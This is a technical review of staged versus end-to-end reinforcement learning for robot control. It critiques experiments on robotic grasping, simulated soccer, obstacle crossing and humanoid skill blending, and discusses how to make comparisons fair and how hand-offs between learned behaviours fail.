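| Strategy | How the parts learned | Result |
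|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The trained behaviours carried out the earlier phases while the next one learned | About as slow as end-to-end |
| Sequential with freezing | The same, but the feature layers stayed fixed once approaching had been learned | About as slow as end-to-end |
| Separate | Hand-engineered controllers carried out all the other phases | Slightly better than end-to-end |
| Separate with freezing | The same, with the feature layers fixed after approaching | 100% success after 6,000 episodes |
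| End-to-end | One network imitated the whole task | At most 60% success after 100,000 episodes |

In all four staged versions, a manual rule switched from one behaviour to the next. Pore and Aragon-Camarasa then trained an arbiter to switch between the behaviours in the best set. They used an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network (the actor) chooses a behaviour and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. A small memory let the arbiter keep track of how much of the task was done. Training the arbiter took about 2,000 more episodes (attempts at the task), which brought the total to 8,000. An arbiter rewarded only for completing the task learned nearly as fast as one rewarded for each correct choice, probably because the task was short and had only three behaviours.

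The table does not show that staging helps in general, since three of the four staged strategies gained little or nothing. Freezing did not help when the behaviours learned in sequence, and separate training without freezing helped only slightly. Pore and Aragon-Camarasa suggest that retraining the feature layers has no benefit once they have learned to interpret the input. That does not explain why sequential training with freezing was slow. Perhaps the hand-engineered controllers always brought the arm to a good starting position, whereas a trained approach behaviour brought it to a slightly wrong one. Chance may also have contributed, since each strategy had only three runs.

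The headline claim is that end-to-end learning needs 95,000 episodes, about twelve times as many as staged training. That number comes from a different method in another paper. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the simulated task and ran several algorithms on it for 95,000 episodes (50 epochs of 1,900 each). This length was fixed for the benchmark, so it does not show when the arm first learned to do the task.

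The robot in that benchmark also had no teacher and learned by trial and error, from a reward of −1 at every step until the block was within 5 cm of the target. The best algorithm used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful one at moving the block to wherever it ended up. An episode that supplies the correct movement at every step contains far more information than one that supplies only this reward. The twelvefold gap therefore reflects the difference between imitation and trial-and-error learning at least as much as the difference between staged and end-to-end training.

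Pore and Aragon-Camarasa's end-to-end network is a better comparison, because it also learned by imitation and had similar feature layers. It peaked at 60%, far below the staged agent. They suspected that the network was too shallow to learn several behaviours at once and that training had stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves, but they did not test a deeper network. The staged agent also had three output layers and an arbiter with memory, while the single network had one output layer and no memory.

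It is also unclear whether both agents could rotate the gripper. The blocks appeared at random angles, and Pore and Aragon-Camarasa present gripper rotation as an extra difficulty that their method handles. They say the end-to-end network controlled only the gripper's three-dimensional position. If the staged agent could also rotate the gripper, the end-to-end network may have been unable to grasp some blocks however long it trained. But the paper describes the outputs of the staged behaviours as three-dimensional positions too, which contradicts its claim about rotation. The benchmark of Plappert and colleagues did not include gripper rotation in its actions either, so the 95,000 episodes may be for an easier task as well as a different method.

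The study shows that an agent can learn behaviours quickly when each one has a good teacher and is trained on stable features. It is weak evidence of how much longer an end-to-end policy would take to train under the same conditions.

### The same lessons for a hierarchy and a single network

Suro and colleagues made a more even comparison with MIND, whose arbiters blend behaviours through weighted averages. Their simulated robot had to collect objects and bring them to a drop zone without hitting obstacles. In a curriculum of six lessons, it first learned to reach an object, reach the drop zone and avoid obstacles. It then learned to reach each target among obstacles, and finally to do the whole task.

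Suro and colleagues compared a hierarchy, in which each lesson trained a new module and left the earlier ones unchanged, with a single network that took the same lessons one after another. The two agents had the same sensors and motors and were close in size, with 1,510 adjustable parameters in the hierarchy and 1,610 in the single network. The researchers also trained a second pair of agents on the final task only, with all the rewards added together.

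| Average number of objects collected | Hierarchy | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Full curriculum, run ends at a collision | 4.63 | 5.19 |
| Full curriculum, run continues after a collision | 9.55 | 7.70 |
| Final task only, run ends at a collision | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Final task only, run continues after a collision | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Which agent did better after the curriculum depended on whether collisions were penalised. When a collision ended the run, the hierarchy lasted for 54% of the available time on average and the single network for 68%. Dividing the number of objects each agent collected by the time it lasted gives about 8.6 objects per full run for the hierarchy and 7.6 for the single network. The hierarchy collected faster but crashed sooner, which is why it came out ahead when crashes had no penalty.

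Suro and colleagues attribute the crashes to the frozen behaviours. The later lessons also had obstacles, so the single network kept practising avoidance. In the hierarchy, those lessons trained only the arbiters, so the avoidance module did not change after its own lesson. The researchers also suggest that working out when to avoid an obstacle and how to avoid it may require some of the same analysis, which a single network can do once but separate modules must each learn.

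The curriculum made far more difference than the modular structure. It raised the single network's score from 0.31 to 5.19 with the collision rule and from 0.39 to 7.70 without it. Replacing the single network with the hierarchy, while keeping the curriculum, lowered the score by 11% in one of these settings and raised it by 24% in the other. When the hierarchy trained on the final task alone, most of its branches went unused and one module had to learn the whole task.

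The curriculum combined easier environments, a separate reward for each lesson and a sensible order of lessons. The agents that trained only on the final task had none of these. Suro and colleagues expected those agents to fail because of their conflicting rewards, but the experiment cannot show which of the three kinds of help the agents needed most.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The published scores have no measure of spread, so the 11% difference in particular may be due to chance. Suro and colleagues also trained each module ten times and built the hierarchy from successful attempts. About one in ten attempts at each of the two target-reaching behaviours were unsuccessful. Being able to replace one bad part is an advantage of a modular agent, but the discarded attempts should count as part of its training.

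### Retraining one behaviour and adding another

Suro and colleagues identified avoidance as the robot's weak skill and tried two ways to improve it. First, they trained it on its original lesson for 2,500 generations of the genetic algorithm instead of 1,000. The avoidance score rose by 10%. After they retrained the arbiters above the avoidance skill, the robot collected 5.31 objects before a collision or the time limit ended the run.

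The second was to retrain the avoidance module from scratch inside the finished hierarchy, scoring it on how well the whole robot collected objects. After 1,500 generations, the robot collected 6.03 objects and lasted for 90% of the available time. Its rate was about 6.7 objects per full run, down from the original 8.6, so it was slower but much safer. Practising within the full task thus helped more than a longer version of the original lesson. Suro and colleagues note that a similar process had helped in earlier work on simulated robot soccer.

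The improved hierarchy beat the single network's 5.19, but it had another 1,500 generations that the single network did not get. The result does support the paper's practical advice to go through the whole curriculum roughly, then return to the weak behaviours, rather than perfect each behaviour before moving on.

Suro and colleagues then gave the robot a battery that ran down and a place to recharge it. They trained a new behaviour for reaching the power source and a new arbiter that combined it with the existing avoidance module. At the top of the hierarchy, they either replaced the old collecting arbiter or kept it and added another arbiter above it. A run now ended with a collision or an empty battery. With the retrained avoidance module, the robot collected 3.99 objects when they replaced the collecting arbiter and 3.73 when they kept it. The robot learned when to stop collecting and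 recharge without being told what counted as a low battery.

With the original avoidance module, the scores were only 1.73 and 1.62. A weak behaviour that several arbiters share can therefore lower performance on every later task that uses it.

The battery experiment best illustrates why somemight choose a modular agent even if it performed no better at first. The designers added new sensors and a new skill without disturbing the old modules. A single network would have needed new inputs, and Suro and colleagues expected it to have to relearn the entire curriculum. They did not run that comparison, so it is unknown how much training the hierarchy saved. A single network can also accept new inputs without retraining from scratch, for example if the new connections start with zero weight.

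### What a fair comparison has to match

The staged and end-to-end agents should have the same total experience, counting the staged agent's preparatory training, failed attempts and any extra runs needed to prepare the next stage. The end-to-end agent should also be able to practise on the easier tasks. Otherwise, a benefit of easy practice can be mistaken for a benefit of modules.

*SAR* (Berg, Caggiano and Kumar, 2023) controlled for both. It trained a simulated human hand with 39 muscles to turn objects to a required orientation. The hand first practised with eight objects for one million steps. Berg and colleagues recorded its muscle activity and extracted 20 synergies, which are groups of muscles that tend to contract together. A new policy, which could activate whole synergies as well as individual muscles, then trained on 100 objects for two million steps.

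They compared this agent with two others that had the same total number of samples and the same learning algorithm settings. The first continued to train the original practice policy on the 100 objects for two million steps, without the synergies. It had the same early experience, so this comparison tested whether easy practice was enough. The second trained on the 100 objects for all three million steps, which tested whether the extra million steps explained the result. The agent with synergies succeeded in over 70% of attempts, while the other two stayed below 20%.

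The gap is large enough to be convincing even with only three runs per method. It shows that the hand benefited from reusing patterns of movement and got little from easy practice alone. In the MIND experiment, by contrast, a single network with the right lessons did about as well as the hierarchy. The hand's difficulty was finding useful combinations of 39 muscles, whereas the collecting robot had two wheels and a claw, and its main problem was learning what to do and when. However, Berg and colleagues did not test a staged agent in the sense used here, because their synergies are not separate behaviours with jobs that a person chose, and no arbiter switches control between them.

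A walking experiment on simulated legs with 80 muscles used a simpler control. One policy trained on flat ground for 1.5 million steps, and a new policy then used the resulting muscle synergies for another 1.5 million. The new policy walked 11.7 metres on average, compared with 0.8 metres for a control policy that trained on the same flat ground for all three million steps. The first policy had not learned to walk either, so a behaviour that fails at its task can still contain movements worth reusing.

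Demonstrations also have to match. If a teacher shows the staged agent how to grasp, the end-to-end agent should receive the same number of demonstrations of the same quality. Pore and Aragon-Camarasa roughly met this condition in the comparison with their own baseline, but not at all in the comparison with the earlier benchmark.

Rewards are harder to match, because separate rewards are part of the reason for staging. The end-to-end agent can be given the sum of the rewards for all the parts, but this can create the conflicts that staging is meant to avoid. A better control trains a single network throughout and gives it the same rewards one phase at a time, so that it differs from the staged agent only in not having separate parts. The single-network version of MIND came close to this.

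The agents also need similar numbers of parameters and access to the same observations, memory and actions. Limiting the actions can be a large advantage. For example, an approach behaviour that cannot close the gripper does not need training time to learn not to close it early.

Human effort is the condition that researchers most often leave out of these comparisons. For the avoidance lesson alone, Suro and colleagues rewarded robots for exploring new areas, moving forward and staying clear of obstacles, and penalised them for collisions, closeness and sudden changes of thrust. A very early version only penalised collisions, and the best robots stood still. The researchers closed one loophole after another until the behaviour looked right. Pore and Aragon-Camarasa had hand-engineered solutions for all three phases before they trained anything, so someone had already solved the task by ordinary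 programming. For a fair comparison, researchers would spend as many hours designing the end-to-end agent's reward and settings as they spent on the staged agent, or at least report the hours spent on each.

### Faster learning, with more errors to multiply

The most informative recent comparison is *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026), in which a simulated arm had to reach a cube, grasp it and lift it by 10 cm. Nouri and colleagues used SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the three behaviours separately and to train an end-to-end policy. They ran each method 15 times. A fixed rule passed control to the next behaviour when the previous one succeeded, so the experiment tests separate training but not a learned arbiter.

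The staged agent needed about 195,000 training steps in total and succeeded in 85.8% of attempts. The end-to-end policy needed about 292,000 steps and succeeded in 91.4%. One of the 15 end-to-end runs failed to learn the task in a million steps and scored zero, while the worst staged run scored 66.7%. The other 14 end-to-end runs averaged about 98%. The average of 292,000 steps excludes the failed run, and counting that run as a million steps raises the average to about 339,000.

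So the end-to-end policy was usually better, but it carried a risk of complete failure. The staged agent's lower score follows mostly from multiplication. It reached the cube in 95.6% of attempts, grasped it in 91.2% of the attempts that got that far, and lifted it in 98.5% of the remainder:

0.956 × 0.912 × 0.985 ≈ 0.858

Some of the staged agent's saving in training steps may have come from stopping at a lower overall standard. Nouri and colleagues stopped training a behaviour once it had succeeded in at least 95% of test episodes three times in a row. Three behaviours that each succeed exactly 95% of the time would complete the whole task in only about 86% of attempts, whereas the end-to-end policy had to reach 95% on the whole task. To match that, each behaviour would have to succeed about 98.3% of the time.

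*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), on spacecraft that catch tumbling objects, gives a different reason to prefer a single policy. It argues that modular controllers tend to accumulate errors at hand-offs, where one controller's assumptions meet the next one's, but that a single policy is much harder to train when the phases have conflicting goals. Hand-offs were not the main problem for Nouri and colleagues, whose behaviours performed nearly as well in the chain as alone, with differences of less than three percentage points. They had trained each behaviour from states in which the previous one had actually finished, so training for grasping started from the positions where reaching tended to end.

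The step counts leave out the steps used to collect those starting states. After training each of the first two behaviours, Nouri and colleagues ran it for another 500 episodes of up to 200 steps to collect the states. If these 1,000 episodes averaged 97 steps, they would cancel the entire saving of 97,000 steps. Successful episodes can end early, so the actual total may have been much lower.

Nouri and colleagues report other differences between the two approaches. The staged behaviours had their own rewards and restricted actions, and a scripted movement closed the gripper and began the lift once the arm was aligned. The end-to-end policy had to learn to control all seven action dimensions, including the gripper. However, its reward gave intermediate credit for approaching and lifting the cube, so the comparison is fairer than if only the staged agent had guidance.

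Nouri and colleagues' navigation experiment gave a much larger gap, but the comparison was less fair. An agent had to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. One behaviour moved the agent to a given point in a room, and another took it through a doorway. In new layouts, the staged agent succeeded in 55.5% of attempts after about 100,000 training steps, while an end-to-end agent succeeded in 2.0% after 500,000. But a person had written the staged agent's route for every layout, including the new ones. The end-to-end agent knew where the doorways were but had to find its own route, and it succeeded only when the goal was in the starting room. They propose a further test in which the end-to-end agent gets the same subgoals and intermediate rewards as the staged agent.

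### Separating structure from staging

Several recent experiments change either the agent's structure or the way it trains, which makes it easier to separate their effects. In *Hierarchical and Modular Network on Non-prehensile Manipulation in General Environments* (2025), robot arms learned to move objects without grasping them. A modular network reached 70.9% success and an ordinary single network 49.8%, with the same algorithm and settings and two billion interactions each. The modules did not learn separate tasks beforehand, so the benefit came from the structure. In a smaller experiment, *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026), modules with learned arbitration also did better than single networks at navigating near a predator. Their average return was −2,799, compared with −3,778 for the best single network, but results varied considerably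 among the six runs.

*From Grasps to Dexterity* (2026) compares hierarchical and end-to-end policies for a robot hand, with and without pre-training on grasps. The hierarchical policies did better with 20, 50 and 100 demonstrations, mainly because they located and grasped objects more precisely. Pre-training improved the hierarchical policy and gave the end-to-end policy moderate gains too. An experiment that pre-trains only the hierarchical policy therefore can't separate the effect of pre-training from the effect of hierarchy.

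Pre-training can also produce skills that fit the final task badly. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) freezes skills learned from recorded data and trains a high-level controller to use them, much like the method described here. One of the older skill-learning methods it tests worked well in a maze when the recordings showed purposeful movement, but failed completely when they came from low-quality exploration.

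Some evidence suggests that training the levels together can avoid this problem. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) compares two ways of learning the internal description of subgoals that a high-level policy uses to direct a low-level one. In a large maze, a simulated humanoid succeeded in 17.2% of attempts when this description was learned beforehand, and in 58.3% when it was learned together with the rest of the agent. Joint training also did better in the other four tasks, but by only 2 and 5 percentage points in the two that involved a four-legged robot and a ball. The experiment concerns a representation rather than finished behaviours, so it does not show that freezing behaviours would lower success rates as much.

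End-to-end training can still produce the division of labour a designer would have chosen. When Arora trained his gated system end to end, its two policies learned the same two skills that he had trained separately for the staged version. In MIND, by contrast, training on the final task alone left most of the modules idle. The written task description that guides Arora's gate may have helped it divide the work. He demonstrated the match on only two skills.

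## Should the simple behaviours stay frozen?

Freezing the behaviours makes the second stage of training easier, but it can limit how well the finished agent performs. Most of the direct evidence comes from simulated robot soccer, where researchers compared frozen behaviours with behaviours that kept learning. The best agents in these experiments usually learned each behaviour on its own task first, then relearned some or all of it as part of the larger task.

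### Layered learning

Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Layered Learning*, addressed tasks that are too complex for an algorithm to learn a direct mapping from sensor readings to actions. A person divides the task into layers, from the simplest upwards, and defines each one as

Lᵢ = (Fᵢ, Oᵢ, Tᵢ, Mᵢ, hᵢ)

Fᵢ is the layer's set of inputs, Oᵢ the set of outputs it can choose from, Tᵢ its training examples and Mᵢ its learning algorithm. Training produces the function hᵢ. Each hᵢ must affect the next layer in at least one of three ways. It can help produce the training examples Tᵢ₊₁, supply some of the inputs Fᵢ₊₁, or rule out some of the outputs Oᵢ₊₁.

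In Stone and Veloso's soccer team, the first layer learned to intercept the ball. A defender received the ball's distance and angle, and its distance a quarter of a second earlier, and chose how far to turn. It collected examples by turning at random while an attacker shot at goal, and kept the turns that stopped the ball. A small neural network trained on about 750 examples stopped 91% of shots on target.

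The second layer estimated whether a pass to a given teammate would succeed. Stone and Veloso produced its training examples by giving the receiver and all the opponents the trained interception behaviour. Passes to random teammates succeeded 51% of the time. When a decision tree trained on these examples chose the receiver, 65% of passes succeeded, as did 79% of those the tree rated most highly.

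The third layer decided whether to shoot or pass, and to which teammate, and it learned by reinforcement during full games. Its inputs were the player's rough position and the second layer's ratings, and it considered only passes that the second layer predicted would succeed. The third layer resembles an arbiter, but the second learns a prediction rather than a behaviour, so layered learning is broader than staged training.

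The definition does not require freezing, but in the original implementation each layer finished learning before the next began. In *Concurrent Layered Learning*, Whiteson and Stone (2003) asked whether that was a mistake.

### What freezing protects and what it costs

Freezing gives the arbiter a stable problem to learn, and it also stops later training from overwriting what a behaviour has learned. *Overlapping Layered Learning* (MacAlpine and Stone, 2018) cites progressive neural networks, which permanently freeze their existing weights after each task. The network then adds a new column of weights, which can use the old columns' outputs.

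Frozen behaviours are also easier to reuse. Tidd's doctoral thesis, *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023), aimed for a library of behaviours that could grow without retraining the existing ones. A frozen behaviour also stays as its engineers tested it. If they measured how often a grasp succeeds from various positions, those figures still apply after the arbiter has been trained, at least for the same positions. If the grasp keeps learning, they have to measure it again.

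The cost is easiest to see with a little notation. Let θ₁ be the behaviours' parameters, θ₂ the arbiter's, and J(θ₁, θ₂) the expected return on the full task. Stage one settles on values θ₁\* that do well on the simple tasks. With the behaviours frozen, stage two can do no better than the left-hand side of

max_θ₂ J(θ₁\*, θ₂) ≤ max_θ₁,θ₂ J(θ₁, θ₂)

The right-hand side cannot be smaller, because a search over both sets of parameters includes θ₁\*. The two sides differ greatly when the simple tasks reward something the full task does not need. But the joint search has more parameters, so an algorithm with limited time may find a worse solution than it would with frozen behaviours. Only experiments can show which effect is larger for a given task.

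Sometimes no order of training gives every behaviour realistic practice. Whiteson and Stone give the example of passing. A player cannot learn to pass properly without knowing how its teammates will try to receive the ball, and they cannot learn to receive without someone to pass to them. Whichever behaviour the agents learn first, they have to practise it with a poor substitute for the other.

### Letting the lower layers keep learning

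Whiteson and Stone tested this in keepaway, a game in which three keepers pass a ball inside a circle while one taker tries to steal it. The keepers learned four behaviours in turn: intercepting the ball, passing it, evaluating possible passes, and getting open to receive one. A hand-written decision tree chose between them.

The third layer, pass evaluation, had the problem just described. The keepers learned it before they learned to get open, so the receivers in its training scenario ran to intercept the ball, whereas in a real game they would first move into space. In one version of the team, pass evaluation stayed frozen while the keepers learned to get open. In the other, a genetic algorithm evolved the two layers together. Over seven runs, the teams that evolved both layers together completed more passes, and the difference was statistically significant after the second generation.

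A badly designed training scenario could have explained this result, so Whiteson and Stone tried another, in which the receivers stood still until a pass was on its way. The frozen version got worse and the concurrent version got better. They also trained the two layers together from scratch, with no separate practice for pass evaluation. This worked better than freezing but not as well as separate practice followed by joint training, so in this game freezing hurt more than the early practice helped.

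Whiteson and Stone limited their claim to this one case. They had found similar mismatches in the lower layers, where they could get equally good results by designing a better training scenario and retraining the layer before moving on, although joint training would have saved them that work.

*Evolving Soccer Keepaway Players through Task Decomposition* (Whiteson, Kohl and colleagues, 2005) extended the comparison to all the layers and added a harder version of the game. In that version, a fifth network, the arbiter, replaced the decision tree and chose which behaviour to use. The taker started at 10% of the keepers' speed and sped up each time the keepers averaged more than two passes per episode.

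| How the parts learned | With the hand-written decision tree | With a learned arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| All together from scratch | Reached the hardest level | Not much better than one network |
| Separately, then frozen | Beat a hand-coded team, but did worse than the other two | Did better than training from scratch, but lost to the hand-coded team |
| Separately, then all unfrozen for the last layer | Reached the hardest level | Did best, and beat the hand-coded team |

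A single network for the whole game never got past the first speed. The results with a learned arbiter, which are the most relevant to staged training, suggest that separate practice matters more as the task gets harder, but that the behaviours should not stay frozen afterwards. The lower layers of the layered teams did get some extra training, although most of it took little computation to simulate.

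The interception behaviour shows what the frozen teams lost. Separate training rewarded it for reaching the ball as quickly as possible. The version that evolved in the full game learned to approach the ball from an angle, which took longer but left the keeper in a better position for the next pass.

### Relearning only the points where behaviours meet

A designer can reopen only the parameters that govern how two behaviours fit together and keep the rest frozen. MacAlpine and Stone call this overlapping layered learning, and the reopened part the seam. They used it to train a simulated humanoid with 22 joints for the 2014 RoboCup 3D simulation competition. The robot learned 19 behaviours, with more than 500 parameters, across 705,000 trials. The training took about five days on a computing cluster and would have taken about 561 days on one computer.

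Standing up after a fall was among the first behaviours the robot learned, because every walking trial would otherwise have ended at the first fall. The robot then learned to walk, but it often fell again if it walked off right after standing up. The walking trials had included standing up, but by the end of training the robot hardly ever fell, so it got little practice at walking off after a fall. MacAlpine and Stone therefore froze the walk and retrained the standing-up behaviours, with a penalty for falling during the steps that followed.

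Kicking had a different mismatch, because the robot learned each kick from a fixed position behind the ball but stopped somewhere slightly different when it walked up to the ball. For the fastest kick, MacAlpine and Stone relearned only the two numbers that set where the robot should stand relative to the ball. Averaged over five runs, this worked better than either freezing the walk and learning the whole kick after it or learning the approach and the kick together. For the slower kicks, they relearned every kicking parameter, because the robot had at least a second to lose its balance before it touched the ball.

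The team won the competition, scoring 52 goals and conceding none. In 3,000 separate test games against the top three teams of 2013, it won 2,852 and lost one. When MacAlpine and Stone switched off most of the kicks and had the robots dribble instead, the average winning margin against one opponent fell from 3.2 goals to 1.6. This drop shows how much kicking helped, but it doesn't test the method used to learn the kicks. The five-run comparison of the fast kick is better evidence for overlapping layers, though it covers only one behaviour. A person also had to decide which parameters to unfreeze wherever two layers met.

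In ball dribbling, a robot with more freedom to relearn played better but learned much more slowly. Leottau, Ruiz-del-Solar and colleagues (2015), in *A Study of Layered Learning Strategies Applied to Individual Behaviors*, trained a simulated humanoid to push a ball towards a goal without losing control of it. The first layer, a set of control rules, made the robot line itself up and walk to a target. The second layer was trained by reinforcement learning. The combined error in the table averages the shortfall from maximum speed and the share of time without control of the ball, so lower is better.

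| What the second layer could change | Share of maximum speed | Time without control | Combined error | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only how distance to the ball affects forward speed | 57.5% | 26.3% | 34.4 | 53 |
| All of forward speed, with alignment frozen | 61.5% | 16.8% | 27.7 | 66 |
| All movements, starting from the first layer's behaviour | 74.8% | 14.7% | 19.9 | 1,391 |
| All movements, with no first layer | 64.4% | 13.9% | 24.8 | 1,594 |

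Freezing alignment cut the number of episodes by a factor of about 21. The episode counts probably show when learning levelled off. Leottau and colleagues say they show when each method reached a combined error of 27, but the best policies from the first two rows scored worse than that in testing. The counts also seem to leave out the training of the first layer.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of freezing. The method in the first row received only the distance to the ball, while the others also received two angles. The first two methods used a single learner, while the last two used three in parallel, one for each direction of movement. Even so, the last two methods differ mainly in whether the robot had earlier training to build on, and the robot with that training had the lower final error.

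### Why hand-offs fail

A robot can perform two behaviours well and still fall over when switching between them. *Training Transition Policies via Distribution Matching for Complex Tasks* (2021) explains that transitions often fail because the second policy never trained on the states the first one produces. The kicks that failed after a walk are an example.

Tidd describes the problem using a controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it will settle into its intended behaviour. If behaviour i stops in state s and Rⱼ is the region of attraction of behaviour j, the chance of a successful hand-off is P(s ∈ Rⱼ). Testing behaviour j from its usual starting states does not measure this probability.

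In one of Tidd's experiments, a simulated two-legged robot had to cross a random sequence of stairs, gaps and hurdles, using a separate behaviour for each. In the main version, every behaviour learned to stand still briefly before it began, which gave the behaviours some states in common. The robot completed 71.4% of the sequences. Tidd also trained behaviours that started from random joint positions. These did well on individual obstacles, but the robot completed only 0.7% of the sequences with them. Testing a frozen behaviour on its own may therefore be of little use in predicting how it will perform in a combination.

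### Making hand-offs work

The simplest remedy is to train each behaviour from the states in which the previous one ends, as Nouri and colleagues did with their robot arm. *Sim-to-Real Learning for Humanoid Box Loco-Manipulation* (2023) applies this to a humanoid with five skills. The walking policy generates slow-walking states from which the robot learns to stand, the standing policy generates the starting states for picking up a box, and so on. At each hand-off, the robot also shifts gradually from one policy's actions to the next's over ten time steps. The behaviours can stay frozen after training, but each is prepared to follow only the behaviours its designer anticipated.

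If two behaviours already share some suitable states, the robot can learn when to switch. For each obstacle, Tidd trained a switch estimator, a network that predicts whether the robot will get across if it changes behaviour now. To collect the data, he started the robot on a different behaviour, switched at a random moment after it detected the obstacle, and recorded the state and the outcome. The 71.4% result used these estimators. Switching as soon as the robot detected the obstacle gave 60.1%, and waiting until its centre of mass was over the supporting foot gave 66.8%. The estimators improved on the better of these two rules by less than five percentage points. The shared standing position made a much larger difference, since the robot almost always failed without it. In all these tests, the robot also received the type of obstacle ahead from the simulator.

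When the behaviours share no suitable states, waiting for the right moment cannot help. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Complex Skills by Learning Transition Policies*, trained additional policies to connect one skill to the next. Rewarding only successful transitions would leave the robot with little to learn from until it succeeded by chance, so they also trained proximity predictors, which estimate how close the robot is to a state from which the next skill can start, and used the estimates as a reward. *Training Transition Policies via Distribution Matching for Complex Tasks* proposes rewarding the transition policy for producing states and actions that resemble those of the next behaviour.

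Tidd's version is the setup policy, which starts as a copy of a simple walking policy and learns to prepare the robot for a particular obstacle. It controls the joints and also outputs a signal that triggers the switch. Its reward comes from the next behaviour's value network. Such networks often overestimate the value of states that they did not meet in training, and a robot between two behaviours is likely to be in one. Tidd therefore scales the value by a measure of confidence based on the temporal-difference error

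δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This error compares the value that the network gave to a state, V(s), with the reward and the next state's value that actually followed.

On a difficult jump, the robot succeeded in 82.2% of attempts with a setup policy, 51.3% with Lee and colleagues' proximity method, and none with a switch estimator alone. On random sequences of five kinds of terrain, setup policies raised the success rate from 1.9% to 71.2%, and none of the obstacle behaviours needed retraining. The comparison with Lee and colleagues covers only one jump, which Tidd chose as a hard case. His robot always returned to walking between obstacles, so it needed only one setup policy per obstacle. A separate policy for every ordered pair of n behaviours would require n(n − 1) policies, or 20 for five behaviours.

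Other methods don't keep the behaviours frozen. They can learn each one separately at first, but further training then changes how the first one ends. Adversarial skill chaining (2021) trains a classifier to distinguish the final states of one skill from the states in which the next can start. The first skill earns extra reward for ending in states that the classifier can't distinguish from good starting states. *Learning to Ball* (2025), on simulated basketball players, trains neighbouring behaviours together so that each adapts to the other. For harder transitions, such as dribbling to shooting, it adds a third policy for gathering the ball, and trains all three together.

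Some recent systems do without separate policies for transitions. *DexStitch* (2026), which teaches robot hands from videos of people, labels the transition as a skill. A single policy performs every skill, including the transitions, and is given the name of the next skill. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) first merged a walking policy and several obstacle skills into one network by distillation. The merged network could perform each behaviour on its own terrain but could not move from one to another, because the skills had been trained only to cross obstacles, not to approach or leave them. With further training in cluttered scenes, it learned when to begin a skill and when to keep walking, without hand-written switching rules. The robot earned a reward for reaching a position behind the obstacle and a smaller one for getting closer, which helped it learn before it had ever crossed one.

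*Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) measures hand-offs directly by starting each of a humanoid's four skills from states in which another skill ended. It compares the full training method with a version that lacks one component. From the usual starting positions, the two differed by only one or two percentage points on kicking and dribbling. When the robot had to kick after dribbling, the full method succeeded in 87.5% of attempts and the reduced version in 78.0%. But the full method was worse at trapping the ball from every starting point. For the skills that involve the ball, the test excluded starting states in which the ball was more than 0.8 metres from the robot, so it does not count cases in which the first skill lost the ball.

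Learned switching can also be the weakest part of a system whose behaviours work well. Tidd trained a large tracked robot to drive through doorways only slightly wider than itself, and trained a separate policy to decide when to use this behaviour instead of the ordinary navigation system. The real robot got through in 11 of 15 attempts when a human operator activated the doorway behaviour, but in only 6 of 15 when the learned policy did. The operator took three actions per attempt instead of one and may have helped in other ways, but the gap was almost as large in simulation, where the success rate fell from 93% to 63%.

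## What have robots achieved with staged training?

Real robots trained in stages have crossed obstacle courses, got up after falls and threaded cables through clips. The most ambitious recent results, in which humanoid robots walk and handle objects at the same time, come almost entirely from simulation.

### Humanoids that walk and handle objects

In *SkillBlender*, Kuang, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained four behaviours for the Unitree H1, a humanoid about 1.7 metres tall with 19 controllable joints. Walking follows a commanded speed and turning rate, reaching moves both wrists to given points while the robot stands still, squatting brings the body to a given height, and stepping places the feet on given spots. The researchers trained each behaviour separately with PPO, using detailed rewards for meeting its goal, for gait and for other aspects of movement. Each behaviour controls the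 whole body by outputting a target position for every joint.

For a new task, a person picks two or three of these behaviours and freezes them. The arbiter then learns to give each behaviour a subgoal, such as a walking speed, and a separate weight for every joint. The robot moves each joint to the weighted average of the positions the behaviours output, so walking can mostly control the legs while reaching mostly controls the arms.

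A softmax function makes the weights on each joint add up to 1. If W̃ᵢ[m] is the arbiter's raw weight for behaviour i on joint m, the final weight is

Wᵢ[m] = exp(W̃ᵢ[m]) / Σⱼ exp(W̃ⱼ[m])

The raw weights lie between 0 and 1, so with two behaviours the softmax can only produce final weights from 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 to e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73. The arbiter therefore cannot give either behaviour full control of a joint. This limit may explain some of the robot's steadiness. When Kuang and colleagues removed the softmax, the robot leaned almost four times as far while carrying a package, and its average joint torque nearly doubled.

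To combine walking and reaching, the arbiter has to set 47 numbers (9 subgoal values and 38 weights), while a policy that controls the joints directly sets only 19. Peng and colleagues had found that learning slowed when their arbiter had more weights to set than the body had joints to control. Here the larger output was apparently worth it, probably because almost any mixture of trained behaviours keeps the robot upright for a while, whereas random joint positions do not.

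Kuang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, using rewards with only one or two terms, most of them based on distances. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over 20 attempts, in centimetres. They trained the end-to-end policy with PPO. The second column of results is for their version of Peng and colleagues' method, which has one weight per behaviour instead of one per joint.

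| Task | Error allowed | End-to-end | One weight per behaviour | SkillBlender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two distant points | 5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Press a button | 5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Close a cabinet | 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Kick a football to a target | 150 | 177 | 160 | 111 |
| Push a box across a table | 5 | 18.4 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Lift a package | 10 | 2.6 | 48.5 | 2.4 |
| Move a box to another table | 5 | 43.3 | 42.1 | 0.7 |
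| Carry a package | 10 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 1.3 |

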